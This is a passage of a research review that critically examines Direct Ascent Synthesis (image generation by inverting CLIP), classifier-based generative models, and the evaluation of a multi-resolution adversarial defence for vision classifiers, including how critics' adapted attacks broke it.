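D'Orazio and colleagues instead kept CLIP fixed and removed the coarse-to-fine schedule from their method, so the search worked on every frequency at once. On 1,000 captions, FID rose from 107.1 to 185.1. FID runs higher on small sets, so these two numbers are comparable only with each other. The model and the target hadn't changed, so the pictures got far worse because of how the search built them.

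So the subject comes from the model, and much of what makes the picture look natural comes from the search. But CLIP can get even the subject wrong. When Kazemi and colleagues inverted "A big dog chasing a small kitten", they got a big kitten chasing a small dog. CLIP's training seldom requires it to distinguish the two scenes. This result is a reason to be careful with the phrase "compositional understanding", which *Direct Ascent Synthesis* applies to its images.

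### Finding the best image is not sampling

Even if CLIP did supply P(x), finding the image that maximizes P(x|t) would not be generation in the usual sense, which means drawing samples that appear about as often as they would in the real data.

A simple case is an image made of 150,528 independent random values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest probability density is all zeros, a flat grey. But there is almost no volume near it, so practically every sample looks like static and lies about 388 units away (the square root of 150,528).

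Diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator, show the same effect. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched these models for their most probable images. They found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures with far higher likelihoods than anything the ordinary samplers produced, although the training data contained no cartoons. If maximising probability doesn't give typical images even when a model has learned P(x), there's little reason to think that DAS samples from a distribution that CLIP has learned.

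A better theoretical case for the strong claim is older than DAS. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, announced "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". A classifier gives each label y a number f(x)[y], called a logit, and turns these into probabilities:

P(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′]), summing over all labels y′

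Grathwohl and colleagues read the same logits as a joint probability of images and labels:

P(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z, and so P(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z, summing over all labels y

This is an energy-based model, in which low energy (here −f(x)[y]) means high probability. One can draw approximate samples from it by following the gradient and adding fresh noise to the image at every step. The noise keeps the process moving around the probable region instead of settling on a peak.

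Ordinary classifier training barely constrains P(x). If the logits for an image are 2 and 0, the classifier gives the first label a probability of 88%. If they are 102 and 100, the probability is the same, but the implied P(x) is e^100 times larger. Training does not penalise that difference. Every classifier contains a formula for a generative model, but training can succeed without making that model a good one.

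Grathwohl and colleagues knew this, so they added generative training, which raised the implied probability of real images and lowered that of the model's own samples. On CIFAR-10, their model classified 92.9% of images correctly, against 95.8% for an ordinary classifier. Its FID was 38.4, while dedicated generators of the time scored about 25. (FIDs on CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO aren't comparable.) *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) still describes such models' image quality as worse than that of dedicated generators.

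Most later work has taken the same approach. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines it with adversarial training to get classification, robustness and generation from one network. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) generates high-fidelity images at 512 by 512 pixels with a model that outputs energies, which shows that a network that only scores images can be an excellent generator. In both cases, however, the researchers trained the network to generate images.

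Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, come closest to testing whether discriminative and generative training teach a network the same thing. They trained 11 versions of one network on the same data, varying only the balance between the two objectives. On all six of their comparisons with human vision, the closest match was a mixture, often near an even split. This fits Fort and Whitaker's view that the boundary between discriminative and generative models is fluid, but it fits less well with their suggestion that both kinds learn similar representations, since changing only the objective changed how the networks behaved. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also reports a difference in behavior. Classifiers built from generative models did better than discriminative ones when test images differed from the training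 data.

### The best reply for the authors

Fort and Whitaker could answer much of this criticism. "Seeds" is a modest word that doesn't imply a finished generator. Every generator's architecture builds in assumptions about images, so it seems unfair to count the stack against DAS. The poor FID sets only a lower bound on CLIP's generative ability. D'Orazio and colleagues lowered FID from 121.6 to 92.7 with a single CLIP model and no photographs, just by changing the search method, and someone may well lower it further. DAS images also score worse on FID for not looking like MS-COCO snapshots, though some of Fort and Whitaker's prompts deliberately asked for the look of computer-rendered art.

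This is a good defence of the weak claim, and it means the benchmark can't show that the ability is absent. But it doesn't justify the claim that "all" discriminative models have the ability. A classifier that tells day from night by average brightness is a discriminative model, and inverting it gives only a lighter or darker blank. That example is artificial, but the real CLIP models trained on 12 and 15 million images also inverted badly. A better search might improve their pictures, but no search can recover a P(x) that training never determined, because two classifiers can agree on every label and still imply quite different distributions of images.

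The evidence fits a much narrower claim than "powerful generative capabilities." Models trained to match images with very large and varied sets of captions keep a good deal of information about what things look like, and a search with sensible assumptions about images can recover some of it.

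## What the method does and does not show about adversarial robustness

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker suggest that robust models, which are hard to fool with adversarial examples, may also be better at generating images, and that the ability to generate images might be a sign of robustness. Later evidence supports the first idea and counts against the second.

### The defence changes the classifier, DAS changes the search

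The 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan changes the network under attack. It takes a 32-by-32-pixel photograph, makes versions 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, resizes them all to the same size and stacks them. The classifier learns to label the whole stack.

The defence also uses the network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer label a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still represent it as a dog. So they trained a small classifier on each layer and combined the classifiers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. Suppose one layer's classifier gives "car" a score of 100 and ten others each give "dog" a score of 5, with every other score at zero. A plain average picks "car". CrossMax picks "dog", because it rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each class, which prevents a single extreme layer from deciding the result.

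DAS does none of this. It leaves CLIP's weights and usual input format unchanged, and uses the stack of resolutions only to represent the image it is building.

In the 2024 paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also made readable images by starting from plain grey and attacking the defended classifier with ordinary pixel steps. The results resembled the target classes. They show four examples for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, to make clear that they hadn't chosen only the best results. The same steps against an ordinary network gave noise. These images were therefore readable because of the change in the classifier, whereas the CLIP pictures were readable because of the change in the search.

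### Why Fort expects readable attacks to go with robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their work on the hypothesis that a model is hard to fool if the attacks on it typically make sense to people. They called this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis.

The hypothesis comes from their explanation of adversarial examples. People have an implicit way of turning what they see into labels, and a training set conveys it only through examples. The trained network labels test photographs, even noisy ones, much as people do, but an attacker can search for other images where the two disagree. If they agreed on every image, any change that altered the network's label would also alter a person's. Attacks would then look meaningful, and very small ones would rarely work.

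This argument starts from a complete match and derives both readable attacks and robustness. It doesn't show that readable attacks imply robustness, because a search finds only some of the images that fool a model and may miss unreadable ones.

Fort sees the same problem in AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions. He called adversarial attacks a "baby version" of it in his LessWrong post, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), and in the title of a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, that November. With both problems, he argues, people try to convey something implicit in the human brain to a machine, and they succeed on average. The remaining failures are too rare for random testing to find, but there are enough of them that a motivated attacker will find some. Fort therefore doubts that developers can make either kind of system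 safe by patching failures one at a time. He considers vision a good place to try out ideas because it is the easier problem and has established benchmarks.

Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in adversarial attacks, warned alignment researchers: "You all have a harder problem. And less time." Fort included the quotation, in English, in his slides for a Czech-language talk in Prague (Fort 2024, *Adversariální útoky*). A month after the talk, Carlini was among the researchers who broke Fort's defence.

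### How the defence fared under attack

Researchers measure such a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. The usual limit on attacks for these datasets is a change of 8/255 to each colour value, about 3% of the full range.

| Evaluation | Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024 | Three defended networks combined | 72% | 48% |
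| Standard attacks, repeated by critics | Trained with the released code | 62% | 48% |
| Critics' first adapted attack, November 2024 (changes too large) | Trained with the released code | 4% | 0.3% |
| Fort's preliminary test, January 2025 | Stronger version | – | above 20% |
| Critics' corrected attack, February 2025 | Trained with the released code | 11% | 14% |

The 2024 figures were measured with AutoAttack, a standard collection of automated attacks. They were remarkable because the networks were built without adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify attacked images correctly and had produced most earlier progress. The best CIFAR-100 entry on the public leaderboard scored 42.67%. The 72% for CIFAR-10 was measured on only 128 test images, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points.

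In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues trained the defence with the published code and roughly reproduced these results. When they adapted the attack to the defence, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

Their explanation was gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to point towards nearby errors. Suppose a score rises steadily as a pixel gets brighter, but the program rounds it to the nearest whole number. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so a search that follows the slope doesn't move, even though higher scores are close by. The defence's random changes to the input and its CrossMax rule had a similar effect. They made the score so jagged that the standard attacks often got stuck, which made the defence look robust.

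Fort and Lakshminarayanan had looked for this problem and judged it very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues checked more directly. They modified the classifier so that every image had a misclassified neighbour within the permitted distance, then ran the original evaluation on it. A sound evaluation should find these neighbours nearly every time, but this one found them in only 60% of cases.

The critics had also made a mistake. Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their code ran in rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of the original photograph. Over 20 rounds, the changes could add up to 160/255, which is more than 60% of the full range and plainly visible. Two of the critics, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the error in December 2024. With the limit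 enforced, Fort measured robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the defence that combined all 54 layers of the network. He called the figure preliminary.

In February 2025, the month the DAS paper appeared, Zhang and colleagues published corrected results of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10, since no attack could change its answer, so 11% is close to no protection. The same classifier would score 1% on CIFAR-100, so 14% shows some resistance to this attack, though it is only an upper bound because a better attack could lower it. Fort's 20% doesn't contradict the 14%, because he tested a different model. Both figures are far below the 48% in the original paper and the 42.67% that adversarial training had already achieved.

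The defended network did well on a standard test but badly on a later test designed for it. This supports Fort's comparison with alignment more than it supports his defence.

### When an attack also changes what people see

Fort also replied that robust accuracy counts every changed answer as a failure, which assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what a person sees. He found that successful attacks on the stronger model sometimes did alter it. At the EPFL lecture he showed two attacked pictures and a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. The 2024 paper contains similar cases. In one, the attack added a stalk to a crab whose body resembled a mushroom cap.

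If a small change turns a picture of a house into a picture of a road, a model that labels it "road" is correct. But the evidence that this happens is two pictures that Fort selected, and he reports neither a count of the audience's answers nor how the audience labelled the unaltered photographs. CIFAR images are tiny and blurry, so people may find some of them ambiguous even without the change.

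The CIFAR-100 model that Zhang and colleagues trained got 64% of images right without an attack and 14% with one, so the attack caused errors on about 50 more images in every 100. For this effect to restore the original 48% accuracy, the attack would have to change people's answers as well as the model's on about 34 of those 50.

### An attacker doesn't have to use the stack

Zhang and colleagues' most relevant conclusion for DAS is that a model with readable gradients isn't necessarily robust, even though many robust models have them. The 2024 defence had "highly perceptually aligned" gradients and almost no robustness. The two properties may still be related, since Roy Ganz and colleagues found in 2022 that training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients also made it more robust. Readable gradients are therefore a hopeful sign in some models, but testing robustness still requires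 a proper attack.

DAS is a clearer counterexample because it leaves the model unchanged. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* suggests that adversarial examples may be "a symptom of optimization that ignores natural image structure". This describes fairly well how DAS avoids them. But DAS doesn't protect CLIP, because an attacker can choose any optimisation, including one that ignores natural image structure. In the paper's ablation, the search returns to adversarial patterns without the stack, shifts and noise. The hypothesis is about how attacks on a model "typically" look, but the same CLIP model can produce static or a picture of a cathedral, depending on the search method.

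Fort's later work measures how much static CLIP accepts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, collected images with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to a prompt, about twice what matching photographs typically score. The search started from random static and used plain pixel steps. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in, using the participation ratio:

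d = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. For photographs of one type of scene it was about 20. For the images that CLIP accepted it was over 135,000, out of a possible 150,528. They all looked like noise, and a prompt made of random letters gave much the same number as "a photo of a bedroom".

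Every search began with static, so the measurement covers the noisy part of what CLIP accepts and does not show how many recognisable pictures score as highly. The noisy part alone is enough to create a security problem, because a region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image, and an attacker can reach it with a small change. Salvatore and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid includes the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. For images the size of CIFAR's, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

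The stack of resolutions can even help an attacker, since some of the images Fort and Lakshminarayanan made with it also misled commercial vision-language models.

None of this counts against the stack as a way of making pictures. Zhang and colleagues end by praising the multi-resolution idea for interpretability, visualisation and "simple and highly controllable image generation" with a single CLIP model. The DAS paper uses it for these same purposes.

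### Robust training makes better generators

The evidence that robust models are good at generation is much stronger. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used the gradients of a single adversarially trained ImageNet classifier to generate images, fill in missing regions and sharpen low-resolution pictures. They did not use a separate generator or a stack of resolutions.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, gives part of the reason. Ordinary training rewards correct answers but hardly constrains the gradients, and earlier work had shown that one can change a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. Adversarial training finds its altered images by following the gradients, so the gradients affect the loss and training shapes them too. A robust model must also ignore faint, scattered changes,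 so a search has to make larger changes to raise the model's score, and these are more likely to form something visible.

Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP produce more realistic images. *Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder* reports an FID (lower is better) of 42.3 for CLIPAG, against 121.6 for three-model DAS and 72.5 for the best method that leaves CLIP unchanged. CLIPAG's images have a slightly lower CLIP similarity than those of DAS (34.7 against 36.9), so a higher similarity score doesn't explain why they look more like photographs. EB-CLIP, a later method by the same researchers, has an FID of 23.4 with a much larger model, about the same as the 23.3 of a latent diffusion model, which is built to generate images. With a smaller model, EB-CLIP's FID is 68.3.

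These methods differ from DAS in both search and training, so the table doesn't show that robustness accounts for the whole improvement. The CLIPAG paper gives a cleaner comparison of ordinary and fine-tuned CLIP, in which only the fine-tuned model had perceptually aligned gradients.

CLIPAG partly supports Fort and Whitaker's larger claim. Its fine-tuning still only teaches the model to match images with texts, so CLIPAG is good evidence that discriminative training can produce a capable generator. But the fine-tuning adjusted 88 million weights, so the result is weak evidence about what an ordinary CLIP already contains.

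Salvatore and colleagues looked for the same effect in 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, again starting from static and adjusting the pixels directly. The more robust the network, the fewer dimensions its accepted images filled. Recognisable pictures appeared only at high robustness and only for some classes. A network with 43% robust accuracy still produced noise for every class. One with 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, the classes for which it accepted the narrowest range of images. Even for those classes, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was between 80 and 140, compared with about 10 for real photographs. More robust networks also produced images with spectra closer to those of natural images, but none reproduced the 1/f² pattern that DAS gets from its stack.

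### Robust models still don't see as people do

If adversarial examples come from a mismatch between human and machine vision, one might expect robust models to have largely closed that gap. This has some support. Francesco Croce, who joined the critics for the corrected evaluation of the 2024 defence, wrote in the abstract for Aalto University's *CS Special Seminar* that greater robustness also brings models closer to human judgements of similarity.

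Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used a trained image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers favour conflicting labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of choices, no better than guessing. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time.

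The experiment's design guarantees the average of 50% across the four classifiers, so that figure is not evidence that they perform poorly. The two classifiers in each comparison always disagree, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown one classifier agreeing with people much more often than the others, but none did.

The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robust accuracy and agreement with people. They point out that adversarial training constrains a model only on images very close to real photographs, and their pictures were not that close. They suggest that generative training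 might help with such pictures, because on smaller image sets such as CIFAR-10, classifiers with a generative component had predicted human labels better than purely discriminative ones.
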